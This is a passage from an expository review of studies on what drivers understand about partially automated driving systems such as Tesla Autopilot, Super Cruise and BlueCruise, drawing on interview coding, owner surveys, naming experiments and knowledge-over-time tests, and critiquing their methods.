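In 2024, Suryana and colleagues used 99 of the Delft interviews to ask whether drivers feel safe when the car does what they want. They removed short and very common words from the transcripts and reduced the rest to their dictionary forms. Then they chose seed words for each topic, such as "brake" for braking and "lane" together with "change" for lane changing. They used "safe", "happy", "relax", "comfort" and "glad" for perceived safety, and "trust", "distract", "rely", "trustworthy" and again "comfort" for trust.

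A program searched each transcript for seed words. When it found one, it checked the next 20 words for another, to find passages that mentioned a driving task and a feeling close together. Common words had already been removed, so 20 words could span several sentences of speech. In the researchers' example, "brake" and "unsafe" fall within 20 words of each other, but the driver mentions a left turn and a quick turn signal in between, and any of the three could have caused the feeling.

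The researchers then classified the passages by hand. They judged whether the driver's feeling was positive or negative, and whether the car had tracked the driver's reasons, which here meant carrying out the manoeuvre as the driver expected. In the table, the number before each slash is the number of mentions in which the car did so, and the number after it is the number in which it did not.

| Driving task | Felt safe | Felt unsafe | Trusted the car | Lacked trust |
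|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 19 / 7 | 0 / 21 | 8 / 2 | 1 / 5 |
| Lane changing | 9 / 4 | 0 / 5 | 4 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Lane keeping | 11 / 0 | 0 / 3 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Accelerating | 2 / 2 | 0 / 8 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 4 |
| All tasks | 41 / 13 | 0 / 37 | 22 / 2 | 1 / 9 |

All 37 mentions of feeling unsafe concerned a car that had not done what the driver wanted, but so did 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe. More than half of those 13 were about braking. Trust followed a similar pattern, with three exceptions. In two, the driver trusted the car although it had not done what the driver wanted. In the third, R015 (the researchers identify drivers by number) lacked trust although the car had done what R015 wanted. R015 accepted that Autopilot might brake faster than a person but still felt obliged to rely on themselves.

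### Why some drivers felt safe anyway

The drivers behind the 13 exceptions gave three kinds of explanation, one of which was good experience. R074 described Autopilot moving into a lane that did not yet look faster. The stated reason was that the lane was faster, and about ten seconds later it was. R074 thought this had happened so often that "it can't be coincidence".

R074 therefore had both a stated reason and a way to check it, unlike most of the drivers. But the check was weak, because neighbouring lanes speed up and slow down all the time, and a driver is more likely to remember the clever choices than the pointless ones. Nobody compared the speeds of the two lanes afterwards.

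R043 felt safe because the car seemed to be the better driver. It kept its turn signal on through the whole lane change, where some people would give only a couple of blinks. This belief could weaken supervision, because a driver can then take any odd manoeuvre as a sign of the car's superior judgement. R043 does not seem to have gone that far. In another part of the interview, quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), R043 described trying each new version of the Beta on the same stretches of road and not using it wherever it repeatedly did something bad.

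R047 and R087 felt safe because they could easily take over. R087 would brake manually if the car was not slowing early enough for a stop sign, and reported never feeling unsafe. R047 kept a foot near the accelerator almost all the time, ready to override any sudden braking. To feel safe, neither needed to know why the car braked late or suddenly. R047's habit would help against phantom braking, but would also make it easy to override braking for a child the driver had not seen.

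Drivers also mentioned taking over from the car when they talked about trust. R103 tapped the brakes or moved the stalk as soon as they had any doubt, and grew more comfortable with the system the more they used it. R100 had to brake when a truck with a long trailer turned into the lane, but still found driving with the system relaxing. R100's account seems to conflict with the researchers' conclusion that drivers always lost trust and felt unsafe when the car failed them in a dangerous situation.

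One driver, R010, had not trusted Autopilot because it often chose the wrong lane, but gained confidence once the car proposed each lane change and waited for approval. A driver who approves a lane change is not surprised by it, but may still not know why the car proposed it.

### What the counts can support

The 125 entries in the table are mentions, and one person could make several. For example, R074 was very impressed by Autopilot's choice of lanes but felt most unsafe when merging onto a highway, and said of early demonstrations to friends and family that "it tried to kill us a couple times". It would be misleading to count R074 as one of the drivers who feel safe.

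Suryana and colleagues count Autopilot and the Beta together, which causes a related problem. R007 thought Autopilot's lane changes had improved greatly and were now about as safe as their own. But R007 also described the Beta making a sudden, pointless lane change in front of a fast-approaching motorcycle, and said they could not look away for half a second while using it. Drivers trusted Autopilot much more, so the link between feeling safe and getting what they wanted may partly reflect the difference between a mature highway system and an unfinished one for city streets.

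The researchers judged both of the things they coded from the same words, so the two are not independent. If a driver complains that the car braked too hard and that it felt unsafe, a coder will almost inevitably conclude that the car did not do what the driver wanted. The perfect score of 37 out of 37 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. The 13 exceptions are more informative because they go against this tendency, but some of them are doubtful. R043, for example, said they liked how the car used its turn signal. R074 presumably wanted to be in the faster lane, and the car moved there before R074 understood why. On Michon's levels, the car arguably served R074's tactical reason and only surprised the driver. The researchers do not report checking whether a second coder would have agreed with them.

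Drivers felt safe in 13 of the 50 mentions in which the car did not do what they wanted, or about one in four. This is not a reliable estimate of how often drivers feel safe when that happens, because the interviewers asked them to recall situations in which they typically felt unsafe, not harmless surprises. Different questions could have produced a quite different proportion.

The study supports a more modest claim, that a driver can feel safe even when the car has not done what he or she wanted. One clear case is enough to show this, and R087 is a good one, because the driver wanted the car to brake earlier, braked when it did not, and reported no fear. Even here, no vehicle data show how late the car was or whether it would have stopped. Suryana and colleagues recommend adding such data in future work. Suryana, the lead author, has since done some of this in simulator experiments, reported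 in the dissertation *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (2026), which also includes the interview studies. The dissertation reports that recorded behaviour can capture some of the tracking condition in specific encounters, but that the tracing condition cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

None of this measures how well drivers understood the car's reasons for its actions. R087's entry in the table would be the same whether or not R087 knew why the car was slow to brake for stop signs.

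### Safety features that failed

Members of the same group analysed the 99 interviews again in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025). They found no driver who felt positive about a safety feature that had failed. The study covered automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, blind-spot monitoring and lane departure avoidance, which corrects the steering to keep the car in its lane. The researchers searched the transcripts much as before, but with a longer list of seed words. They compared each driver's account of a feature with Tesla's description and coded whether the driver felt positive or negative about it.

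Drivers were mostly happy with the lane and blind-spot features. In more than 80% of the mentions of each, the feature worked as Tesla said it should and the driver felt good about it. Opinions on emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. R091 was grateful for a warning about a car veering in from the next lane, whereas R073 had to take over to avoid a piece of wood that the car would have driven over. R061 felt unsafe because bright sunlight could blind a side camera. Drivers felt negative whenever a feature failed to work as described.

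This seems to contradict the 13 cases from 2024, but the later study looked at different functions. When a car starts slowing for a stop sign a little later than the driver would like, the driver can calmly correct it. Drivers are unlikely to feel positive about a car that doesn't respond to debris at highway speed, because the feature has failed at its only purpose.

The two papers also measured the driver's wishes differently. In 2024, the researchers judged what the driver wanted the car to do and compared it with how the driver felt. In 2025, they used perceived safety and trust as a proxy for whether the car had met the driver's expectations. By that measure, a driver who feels safe got what he or she expected by definition, so the 2025 study could not have reproduced the earlier finding. The later paper instead compares the driver's feelings with the manufacturer's description.

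Another reason to be careful with the zero is that drivers can report only the failures they noticed. If a blind-spot monitor misses a motorcycle and the rider brakes in time, the driver may never find out and will go on feeling safe. Interviews could not uncover such a failure, but vehicle data could.

Deciding what counts as a failure also took some judgement. R076's car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues classify this as a malfunction of lane departure avoidance, but also say the feature worked as intended because it kept the car in its lane.

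Drivers fairly often had negative feelings about a feature that worked. R006's car would brake sharply for a vehicle turning off about 200 metres ahead. R006 knew what the car was braking for but thought it was wrong to brake, because he or she could see that the vehicle would be gone in time. In the 2024 material, R065 knew that the car slammed on its brakes when it detected a pedestrian at a crossing, and trusted it less for that reason. So a driver may feel uneasy about the car and still understand it well.

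### What drivers knew about the system in general

In the 2025 paper, Suryana and colleagues also applied the tracing condition, with the driver as the person who must meet it. They measured the driver's knowledge against two of Tesla's instructions, to stay alert and to keep both hands on the wheel. In the interviews, 39 drivers described driving with both hands on the wheel and 13 with one, and 19 agreed that they had to keep control and responsibility. These answers show whether drivers knew and followed the rules for supervising the car. A driver could do both without knowing when the car changes lanes. The researchers recommend that future studies explicitly examine drivers' mental models.

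Nordhoff and Hagenzieker come a little closer to testing drivers' understanding, with four statements that drivers had to confirm or reject. Even in this well-informed group, 17% agreed that Autopilot made driving autonomous, while 79% correctly disagreed. Most drivers (90%) correctly agreed that it was a hands-on feature. When asked whether the Beta was safer than a human driver, 63% said no and 22% said yes. The remaining statement was "There are no safety issues with Autopilot", and 75% answered yes. That is alarming if they understood the question, but agreeing with a negative statement is confusing, and some may have meant the opposite.

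These statements concern what kind of system the driver has, and someone who answers them all correctly may still misread a particular manoeuvre. Several drivers said they felt safe or trusted the car partly because they understood it. R031 felt safe because they knew the system's boundaries, and R073 said that the driver and the car now understood each other. The interviews did not test whether they were right. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker conclude that even drivers with a correct mental model did not always use the system properly.

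One driver, R044, thought that shadows and oncoming traffic caused phantom braking. This theory is plausible, and it implies that the car would rarely brake for nothing on a divided road at night. Relying on this, R044 sometimes sat cross-legged in the driver's seat, while admitting that this was wrong. R044 also regularly hung a weight on the steering wheel so that the car would register a hand there.

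On a long drive home from Maryland, R044 was listening to music and not paying attention when the car signalled and began to move towards an exit. R044 took this for a malfunction and switched the system off, then looked at the map and saw that it was the right exit for the planned route. This is one of the clearest incidents in these papers of a driver mistaking the reason for a manoeuvre and then discovering the right one. Better general knowledge of the system would hardly have helped, because R044 had lost track of where the car was.

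Inattention of this kind was mostly a problem with Autopilot. Nordhoff and colleagues found that drivers relaxed over time on highways, but watched the Beta closely because they expected it to make mistakes. One proposition accompanying Suryana's dissertation is that only a continuous sense of possible danger will keep a driver feeling responsible. In the interviews, drivers who spoke about responsibility accepted it, and a sense of danger seems instead to have changed how closely they watched. A driver who isn't watching will miss things that would have explained the car's next move, such as a slow truck or an exit sign.

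### Comparing the display with the road

Tesla's screen shows the vehicles, lane markings and other objects that the software has detected. Some drivers compared this display with what they could see themselves. R032 liked to do this constantly, looking for things the car had not yet detected, and judged the display about 95% accurate. R087 felt safer because "I can see what it sees".

Comparing the screen with the road is a sensible way to supervise a car, because a driver who sees a cyclist that the screen does not show can get ready before the car does anything wrong. The 95% estimate is only an impression, though, and it concerns whether objects appear on the screen. The car can detect everything correctly and still move left for a reason the driver has not guessed.

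R099, who had no peripheral vision on the right side, relied on the display to avoid merging into somebody. R032 could catch an error by looking at the road, but R099 would often be unable to without turning to look. Both drivers were pleased with the display, and Suryana and colleagues put their remarks in the same positive category.

R011 made the best use of the display, showing the interviewer a video of a failed turn into the entrance of a shopping strip, where the road widened into two lanes with no marking between them. R011 pointed out that the screen showed the lanes incorrectly and that the planned path led into nothing, and attributed the error to something the car had failed to register. This was a proper explanation of the car's action, supported by evidence, although R011 still could not know whether the camera, the map or the planning software was at fault. R011 also had time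 to study a recording, which a driver does not have during a turn.

### Looking for the car's reason

Nordhoff and De Winter analysed drivers' answers to two questions: whether and why they switch the system off, and when it switches itself off. Nordhoff later published a revised version as *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* (2024). One category covers cases where the system handed back control and the driver did not know why. R001's car started beeping and issued a takeover request on what the driver called "not a regular road", and R001 could not tell what had triggered the request. R076 had the same experience on an empty freeway and at a traffic light. Sometimes the car gave an unhelpful explanation, as when R064 learned only that there had been a system error.

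Each category in the paper is based on at least five mentions, but the paper gives no counts, so it is unclear how common such puzzles were. People asked why they switch a system off will also tend to talk about its failures, and would rarely mention a lane change that made sense to them.

Unwanted lane changes also puzzled drivers. R072 wanted to stay in the right lane for a coming turn, but the car moved left and then came back. R100 was on an empty divided highway in North Carolina when the Beta tried to move into the left lane. R100 corrected it, but it tried again. When it tried a third time as another driver was passing, R100 switched it off. R100 had looked for a reason in the traffic and found none. The attempts may have had another cause, such as the route or a preference for one lane, or they may have been a mistake, but a driver could not tell which from behind the wheel.

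Several drivers at first assumed that the car had a good reason for its unexpected movements. R071 said that needless wiggles in the lane were worrying because they suggested that the car had noticed something the driver had missed, perhaps a cat. After the Beta swerved so hard that the wheel bent R096's wrist, R096 saved the dashcam video to see whether there had been a person or an animal in the road. R096 found nothing and concluded that the car had had no reason to swerve.

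The video could not prove that, because it showed the road and not what the software had registered. The car may have reacted to a shadow or a misread lane line. R046 had a similar difficulty after their car braked from 80 to about 40 miles an hour on an interstate in perfect weather. R046 looked for a report of the event, found nothing and stopped using the system for about a month.

In other cases, drivers saw the reason afterwards. Nordhoff and colleagues quote R075, whose car braked at an intersection although the light was green. R075 was confused until another car sped across in front. If the other car had stopped in time, R075 might well have described this as phantom braking. Drivers seem to judge whether the car had a reason largely by whether they later see one, so they will sometimes blame the car for braking sensibly.

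Some drivers had worked out explanations that let them predict the car's mistakes. R038 knew of a freeway corner where the map was wrong and always switched Autopilot off before reaching it. R071 could predict that after moving back into the right lane the car would pull out again about five seconds later to pass another vehicle, and sometimes turned automatic lane changes off to avoid looking like a crazy driver. R096 believed that the Beta would run a stop sign that was missing from its map, because the cameras would recognise the sign too late. The driver tried this at 45 miles an hour, and the car stopped only after passing the sign. This tested R096's prediction of what the car would do, but to show that the map was responsible, R096 would also have had to approach a mapped sign at the same speed.

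Drivers could also understand the car's reason and still dislike it. The Beta at first rolled slowly through some stop signs, as many American drivers do, until the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, intervened. R038 and R094 knew this was why their cars now came to a full stop at an empty junction. The full stops reflected the regulator's reasons, and R094 had begun to use the Beta less as a result.

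Taking over makes it harder to learn what the car would have done. R067 intervened in a turn that looked dangerous, but a passenger thought the car would have made it. "You don't know if it would have turned itself because you intervened," R067 said. R012 had the same problem with left turns through a gap in oncoming traffic, and was sometimes unwilling to find out whether the car would accelerate hard enough. These decisions were reasonable because waiting to find out could have caused a crash, but they left the drivers' beliefs about the car untested. R070 was "pretty sure" that the car would stop behind traffic that slowed quickly, but braked by hand about 80% of the time and so seldom found out.

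## Surveys and knowledge tests of drivers

The Delft interviews recorded what Tesla drivers believed about their cars, but seldom whether those beliefs were correct. Researchers can use a survey to check drivers' beliefs if they already know how each system behaves. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested what four systems do when the driver turns the wheel, then asked owners of those systems what their own system does.

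### What owners think happens when they steer

When a driver steers towards the far side of the lane to pass a wide trailer, some cars keep the automatic steering on, which engineers call cooperative steering, and others switch it off. In *Design intent gets lost in translation* (2024), Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues surveyed 1,260 regular users of four systems between August 2023 and March 2024. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist stayed on when the driver steered, whereas Tesla's Autopilot and GM's Super Cruise switched off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) adds that a Tesla driver then had to switch the steering back on. Super Cruise could resume by itself, but only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering.

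The researchers showed owners a video of a car moving gently from one side of its lane to the other, and asked how their own system would respond. In all four groups, most people thought the system would stay on, and a small minority thought it would switch off completely. Most Ford and Nissan owners were right, but Tesla and GM owners gave much the same answers, so the correct answers probably had little to do with knowledge of the particular car. Mueller and colleagues suggest that people expect steering support to stay on because other safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, do.

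If a Tesla or GM owner with this belief nudges the wheel, lets go and drifts towards the trailer, she may easily think the system is steering badly when it isn't steering.

Owners were also confused about whether they could take their hands off the wheel. The last column of the table is about a video in which a pickup with a trailer swerves in and out of the next lane.

| System | When the driver steers | Allows extended hands-free driving | Owners who thought it allowed 30 seconds or more | Owners who would keep both hands off near the swerving pickup |
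|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Autopilot | switches off | no | 45% | 9% |
| GM Super Cruise | switches off | on some roads | 34% | 11% |
| Ford BlueCruise | stays on | on some roads | 47% | 7% |
| Nissan ProPILOT Assist | stays on | no | 38% | 3% |

More Tesla owners than GM owners thought they could drive hands-free for half a minute, although of the two systems only GM's allowed it. GM and Ford advertise hands-free driving heavily, yet 59% of GM owners and 46% of Ford owners thought their systems were not meant for long stretches of it. Underestimating the system in this way is safer than overestimating it, as the Tesla owners did.

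Owners of cooperative systems (Ford and Nissan) were 48% less likely than Tesla and GM owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel beside the swerving pickup (95% confidence interval 22% to 67%). When the pickup drove steadily but right on the lane line, they were 40% less likely (9% to 61%). These are relative differences between small groups. Near the swerving pickup, about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would keep their hands off, compared with about 10% of Tesla and GM owners, and most people in every group said they would put both hands on the wheel.

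Mueller thinks that drivers may be reluctant to intervene if they have to keep switching the system back on. If so, owners have adapted to a feature that most of them describe wrongly, and a questionnaire will miss some of what they have learned. However, the drivers reported only what they intended to do, and Tesla buyers may differ from Nissan buyers in ways that the researchers could not fully adjust for, even after accounting for how often each person normally drove hands-free.

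The people surveyed probably knew more than most owners. To qualify, they had to look at a picture of a dashboard from their carmaker and point out the indicators for the set speed, whether the system had detected a vehicle ahead, and whether it was helping to steer. 1,491 people failed this task, the same number as qualified for the survey. Some of those who failed may have had a different dashboard from the one pictured, or no such system at all.

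### Ford's own studies

Ford had found similar confusion while developing BlueCruise. It gave the results to the federal road-safety regulator during an investigation of fatal crashes, and The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More* described them in 2026.

In June 2018, Ford had more than 40 people drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise on a highway in Michigan. One in four believed that if the automatic steering failed and the car veered out of its lane, Super Cruise would bring it back, when in fact the driver was supposed to do so. 80% missed the first warning, a flashing green light, though they noticed later ones. Singer and Jenness (2020) explain in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* that in the 2018 version of Super Cruise, a steady green light on the steering wheel meant that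 the system was steering. Only the flashing distinguished the first warning from this normal signal, which may explain why new users overlooked it.

In 2019, Ford tested its own unfinished system on Highway 101 in California. This time 60% of drivers believed that the car would return to its lane by itself. A driver who believes this may wait for the car to correct itself after it crosses a lane line. The two studies used different cars and drivers, so the 60% does not show that Ford's system was more confusing than GM's. More than half of the drivers in Ford's test also failed to press the right button for adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and a distance from the car in front. When Ford simulated an event that required drivers to take over, 10% did not respond to the first prompts.

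GM replied that the 2018 study does not reflect its current system or how familiar customers now are with hands-free driving. It added that Super Cruise has covered 800 million miles. Ford said it had improved the dashboard graphics and the wording of alerts before the 2021 launch, and that nearly all participants in its pre-launch tests understood the critical parts of the system after one drive. It also said that neither customer feedback nor its own research had shown any confusion since.

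Both companies are right that the studies are old and their participants were new to the systems. But the owners IIHS surveyed were regular users, more than two years after BlueCruise went on sale, and many were still wrong about basic features. The number of miles people have driven with Super Cruise is not evidence of what they know about it.

### What a name suggests

Drivers may form expectations of a system from its name before they use it. In a survey by the motorists' association AAA, *What's In A Name?* (2018), 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car alone. IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019) reports a survey of more than 2,000 drivers who were told only the names of five Level 2 systems. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot".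 No more than 33% thought so for any of the other systems, including Super Cruise, although it was the only one of the five that did not warn drivers for taking their hands off the wheel.

These surveys measured first impressions, mostly among people who did not have the systems. They were also done before Tesla dropped the Autopilot package in the United States, and the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" may give a different impression.

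In a 2019 experiment, Singer and Jenness taught 90 people to use the same Cadillac with its logos covered. Half were told its system was called "DriveAssist" and got materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and got materials that stressed what it could do. Both sets contained the same basic safety information, and people learned from a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road.

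Afterwards, 88 of the 90 correctly said that they could take their hands and feet off the controls but had to watch the road and be ready to act. In all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane or a car moving over from the next one, the AutonoDrive group was nevertheless more confident that the car would prevent a crash. That version of Super Cruise could not take evasive action. The AutonoDrive group was also more likely to believe that the system responded to vehicles beside and behind the car. These differences often persisted after a drive of about 35 minutes. Because the name and the emphasis changed together, the experiment cannot show how much the name contributed.

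A driver with a false belief of this kind has a wrong explanation ready before the car acts. For example, if the car wobbles beside a truck, a driver who thinks the system monitors the next lane may believe the car is deliberately moving away from the truck.

### Reading the display

The dashboard could correct such a belief if drivers understood it. In *Effects of training and display content on Level 2 driving automation*, Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues (2020) showed 80 people videos filmed from the driver's seat of a 2017 Mercedes E-Class, with the dashboard visible. Half of the participants had first had a short introduction to the dashboard's symbols. After each video, the researchers asked what the cruise control and the automatic steering were doing and, if either was inactive, why.

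This is the closest any of these tests comes to having drivers explain why the car acted as it did. The researchers chose the scenes, so they knew that the steering had stopped because the lane markings had disappeared, or that the car showed no vehicle ahead because the vehicle was still out of range.

Nearly all participants could tell when the car had changed speed or detected a vehicle. Most struggled to understand the display when the car had not yet detected a vehicle ahead, and the introduction made no difference. Most participants who had not had the introduction also had trouble recognising that the steering was inactive. The introduction helped participants notice this and understand why, but even those who had received it often could not explain the reason.

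Participants did better when the car was doing something than when it had stopped doing something or had failed to notice something, which is when the driver is most needed. The videos may have made the task easier than it is on the road, because participants didn't have to drive, or harder, because they couldn't feel the steering wheel go slack.

Psychologists call a mistake about which state the system is in mode confusion. It can affect even experienced users. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026), the American football coach Kyle Shanahan crashed after wrongly assuming that Tesla's system, which he had used for years, was on. In Ohio, a driver blamed cruise control for a crash in his Ford pickup, but Ford said it had been off.

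### Knowledge and confidence

A wrong answer on a test may be a guess or a firm belief, and the two have different consequences on the road. A driver who is sure that her car will stop for a motorcycle has less reason to watch the car closely than one who doesn't know whether it will.

In *Knowledge of and Trust in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, DeGuzman and Donmez (2021) tested 364 drivers in the United States and Canada between April 2020 and January 2021 on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance, the two functions that partial automation combines. Of these drivers, 102 had at least one of the functions in their own car, and the other 262 had never used either. The drivers answered 51 questions about adaptive cruise control and 38 about lane keeping assistance, such as whether glare would cause difficulty, and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. DeGuzman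 and Donmez checked owners' answers against the manuals for their cars, and added common limitations that a manual had left out.

A correct answer earned its confidence rating in points, a wrong answer lost as many, and "I don't know" counted as zero. For a test of n questions, the total S can therefore lie anywhere between −7n and 7n, and DeGuzman and Donmez converted it to a percentage:

score = 100 × (S + 7n) / 14n

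Someone who answered "I don't know" to every question would score 50%. The owners averaged 55.7% on cruise control and 55.9% on lane keeping, while the non-owners averaged 53.3% and 54.5%. Drivers had some knowledge, but they lost most of the credit for it by giving wrong answers confidently.

Drivers were also more likely to overestimate the system than to underestimate it. They got 39–45% of the answers wrong when a mistake meant overestimating it, but fewer than 25% when a mistake meant underestimating it. Their average confidence in these wrong answers was between 4.5 and 5.6 out of 7. Among owners, 37% believed that lane keeping assistance would steer around danger.

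A tendency to answer "yes, it can do that" makes drivers more often right about real abilities and more often wrong about imaginary ones, so the researchers measured this tendency separately from knowledge. They measured knowledge by how well a driver's answers distinguished real abilities from imaginary ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For cruise control, owners scored 0.62 and non-owners 0.59, too small a difference to rule out chance. For lane keeping, both groups scored 0.64. However, owners were more inclined than non-owners to say that the system could do whatever the question described.

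Owners had a higher opinion of the system than non-owners but did not detectably know more about it. DeGuzman and Donmez suggest that drivers seldom run into a limitation and may not recognise it when they do, much like the Tesla drivers who could not tell why their cars had braked. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that ownership changed anyone's opinion. A third of the owners drove Toyotas, and many had only simple versions of these functions, so the results are less informative about cars that change lanes by themselves.

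AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Mapping Comprehension of ADAS across Different Road Users* (2023), a larger survey of 2,529 American adults, found much the same pattern three years later. It compared the quarter who knew most about the two functions with the quarter who knew least. Both groups rated their own knowledge about equally, so self-ratings were almost useless as a guide to actual knowledge. The more knowledgeable group trusted the systems less.

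The foundation then sorted people by knowledge and confidence. Those who knew little but were confident used the systems most often and rated their own driving higher than the other groups did. Frequent use without trouble may make people confident, or confident people may use the systems more. Either way, a carmaker that relied on its most frequent users' own ratings of how well they understood the car would overestimate drivers' understanding.

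Some drivers do not know which functions their car has. In *Do I have it?*, Mohammad, Kim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,487 American owners of cars that came with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance as standard. Although owners were generally confident, 17.1% wrongly believed that their car lacked adaptive cruise control, and 29.4% that it lacked lane keeping assistance. A driver who does not know that her car has lane keeping assistance may suspect a mechanical fault when she feels the wheel pull back towards the centre of the lane.

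### From a system's limits to its reasons

Almost all of these questions are about a system's general limits, and knowing those limits does not tell a driver why the car braked a moment ago. But a driver who misunderstands the limits will think some explanations are possible when they are not.

Above 62 miles an hour, the cruise control in Ford's BlueCruise does not respond to stationary objects, as Jacobs explains in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes*. Ford designed it this way to prevent phantom braking for bridges and roadside signs. At those speeds, the car relies on other systems, such as automatic emergency braking, to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle, and they may not react in time.

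Suppose a driver is using BlueCruise at 70 miles an hour behind a van, and a car has broken down further ahead in her lane. The van slows to 65, and her car slows too, only to keep its distance from the van. She believes that cruise control brakes for anything in the lane, so she concludes that it has detected the broken-down car. The van then moves into the next lane. With no moving vehicle in front, her car speeds up again towards the stationary one. She expects it to brake at any moment, because she thinks it braked for that car a few seconds earlier.

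She misread why the car had slowed because she was wrong about the limit, and the misreading seemed to confirm her mistake. A driver who knew about the 62-mile-an-hour limit could have ruled out the broken-down car as the cruise control's reason for slowing. She would still have had to work out that the car was following the van and had not, for example, slowed for a bend, but she would have known to brake as soon as the van moved over.

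A question such as "Would your car's cruise control have difficulty with a stopped vehicle?" is a general form of the "what if" test. A wrong answer is a useful warning that the driver may misunderstand the system, but a right answer is weaker evidence of understanding, since a driver may remember a sentence from the manual without applying it to a stopped van ahead.

The tests also leave out the manoeuvres that are hardest to interpret. The IIHS survey excluded Full Self-Driving and Tesla's automatic lane changes on highways, and Singer and Jenness used a version of Super Cruise that could not change lanes. None of these studies included a question about why a car had changed lanes unprompted. New versions of these systems will also soon make some of the existing answers out of date. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that Ford will introduce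 a second generation of BlueCruise in 2027.

### Whether drivers need to know every limit

DeGuzman and Donmez needed 89 questions to cover two functions, and drivers are unlikely to remember 89 answers, let alone revise them after each software update. Most drivers neither seek nor receive formal instruction, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with partial driving automation systems* (2025). DeGuzman and Donmez also found no link between owners' knowledge of the limits and their trust in the system, although they had too few owners with lane keeping to rule out a link. They propose teaching drivers that the system is fallible and that they must watch the road, without trying to teach every limitation.

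*Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations* (2022) compared training about limitations with training about responsibility, and found no difference in what people knew afterwards or in how much they intended to rely on the system. Both kinds of training lowered trust in situations where the system might not work.

The simulator study *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024) found that, when there were no signs of trouble on the road, drivers with responsibility training took fewer glances of three seconds or more at a distracting task than drivers with limitation training or none. DeGuzman and colleagues also found that drivers with limitation training took over more slowly than the other groups, including those with no training. They may have been comparing the scene with the limitations they had memorised, though takeover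 times alone cannot show this.

This is good evidence about how to make drivers watch the road, but weaker evidence that knowing the car's limits doesn't matter. Nearly everyone in Singer and Jenness's experiment knew that the driver had to stay alert, yet the AutonoDrive group still expected the car to avoid crashes that it could not avoid. The driver behind the van could also watch the road the whole time, see the broken-down car, and still wait for her own car to brake.

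Teaching drivers a few of the car's limits along with the driver's responsibility may work better than teaching only one of the two. In the simulator, responsibility training helped more in events it had covered, where drivers spent more of their time looking at the early signs of trouble. The limits most worth teaching are probably those that drivers often get wrong and that leave little time to react, such as cruise control that does not respond to stopped vehicles at highway speed.

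## Studies over time: experience and trust

DeGuzman and Donmez compared owners with non-owners but tested each driver only once, so they could not tell whether the owners had learned anything since buying their cars. Other researchers have tested or observed the same drivers repeatedly over weeks or months. Most of the studies that scored drivers' knowledge concern adaptive cruise control, which is only one of the two functions that make up partial automation.

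### Six months with a new car

Carney, Gaspar and colleagues (2022), in *An Examination of How Longer-Term Exposure and User Experiences Affect Drivers' Mental Models*, recruited 39 people who had bought their first car with adaptive cruise control within the previous six weeks. The 37 who finished took the same test six times over about six months. The test had 20 true-or-false statements, including the false statement that the system reacts to a cone or a tire in the road, and three traffic scenes in which drivers had to describe what the car would do. Eight of the 23 questions were about what the system does and 15 about its limits. Drivers also rated their confidence in their true-or-false answers from 1 to 4, and the researchers divided these ratings by 4 to get a percentage.

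| Week | Confidence | Correct on all questions | Correct on the system's limits | Correct on what the system does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.6% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 89.5% |
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 60.0% | 88.5% |
| 4 | 79.4% | 73.7% | 64.5% | 90.2% |
| 8 | 80.2% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 82.5% | 70.6% | 64.3% | 86.8% |
| 24 | 84.1% | 74.9% | 65.9% | 87.8% |

Knowledge rose by about six points, which could be due to chance in a group this small (p = 0.08). Confidence rose by more than 13 points, which is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). A driver with no confidence still scores 25%, so the two percentages are on different scales and only their trends are worth comparing.

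Drivers knew what the system does almost from the start, but they knew much less about its limits. The owners began by getting 57.5% of the questions on limits right, compared with the roughly 40% someone would get by guessing on the true-or-false questions and leaving the three scenes blank. Most of their improvement came in the first month. After that, their scores hardly changed, while their confidence kept rising.

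Drivers differed widely from one another. After six months, Carney and colleagues sorted the 37 owners by final score and confidence. Twelve of them, about a third, were confident but often wrong, with average confidence of 89.8% and an average score of only 67%. Another ten had both high scores and high confidence. Since the first test, the first group's scores had fallen by 3.6 points while their confidence had grown by 18.5. The fall in scores may partly reflect the sorting, because drivers with low final scores are more likely to have had a bad last test.

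A short period of teaching seems to do more. *The impact of drivers' mental models of advanced vehicle technologies*, from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, describes an earlier experiment in which drivers with thorough training scored 93% and drivers with almost none scored 66%. After six months with their own cars, the new owners scored closer to the 66% group. Carney, Gaspar and Horrey conclude in *Longer-term exposure vs training* that use did not bring drivers up to the level of people who had received a short but extensive introduction. The comparison probably overstates the effect of training, because the researchers had also screened people for the two groups. But the 27 owners tested in a simulator also responded later than the trained group had when they met a slow motorcycle that the cruise control ignored.

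### What drivers learn and what they forget

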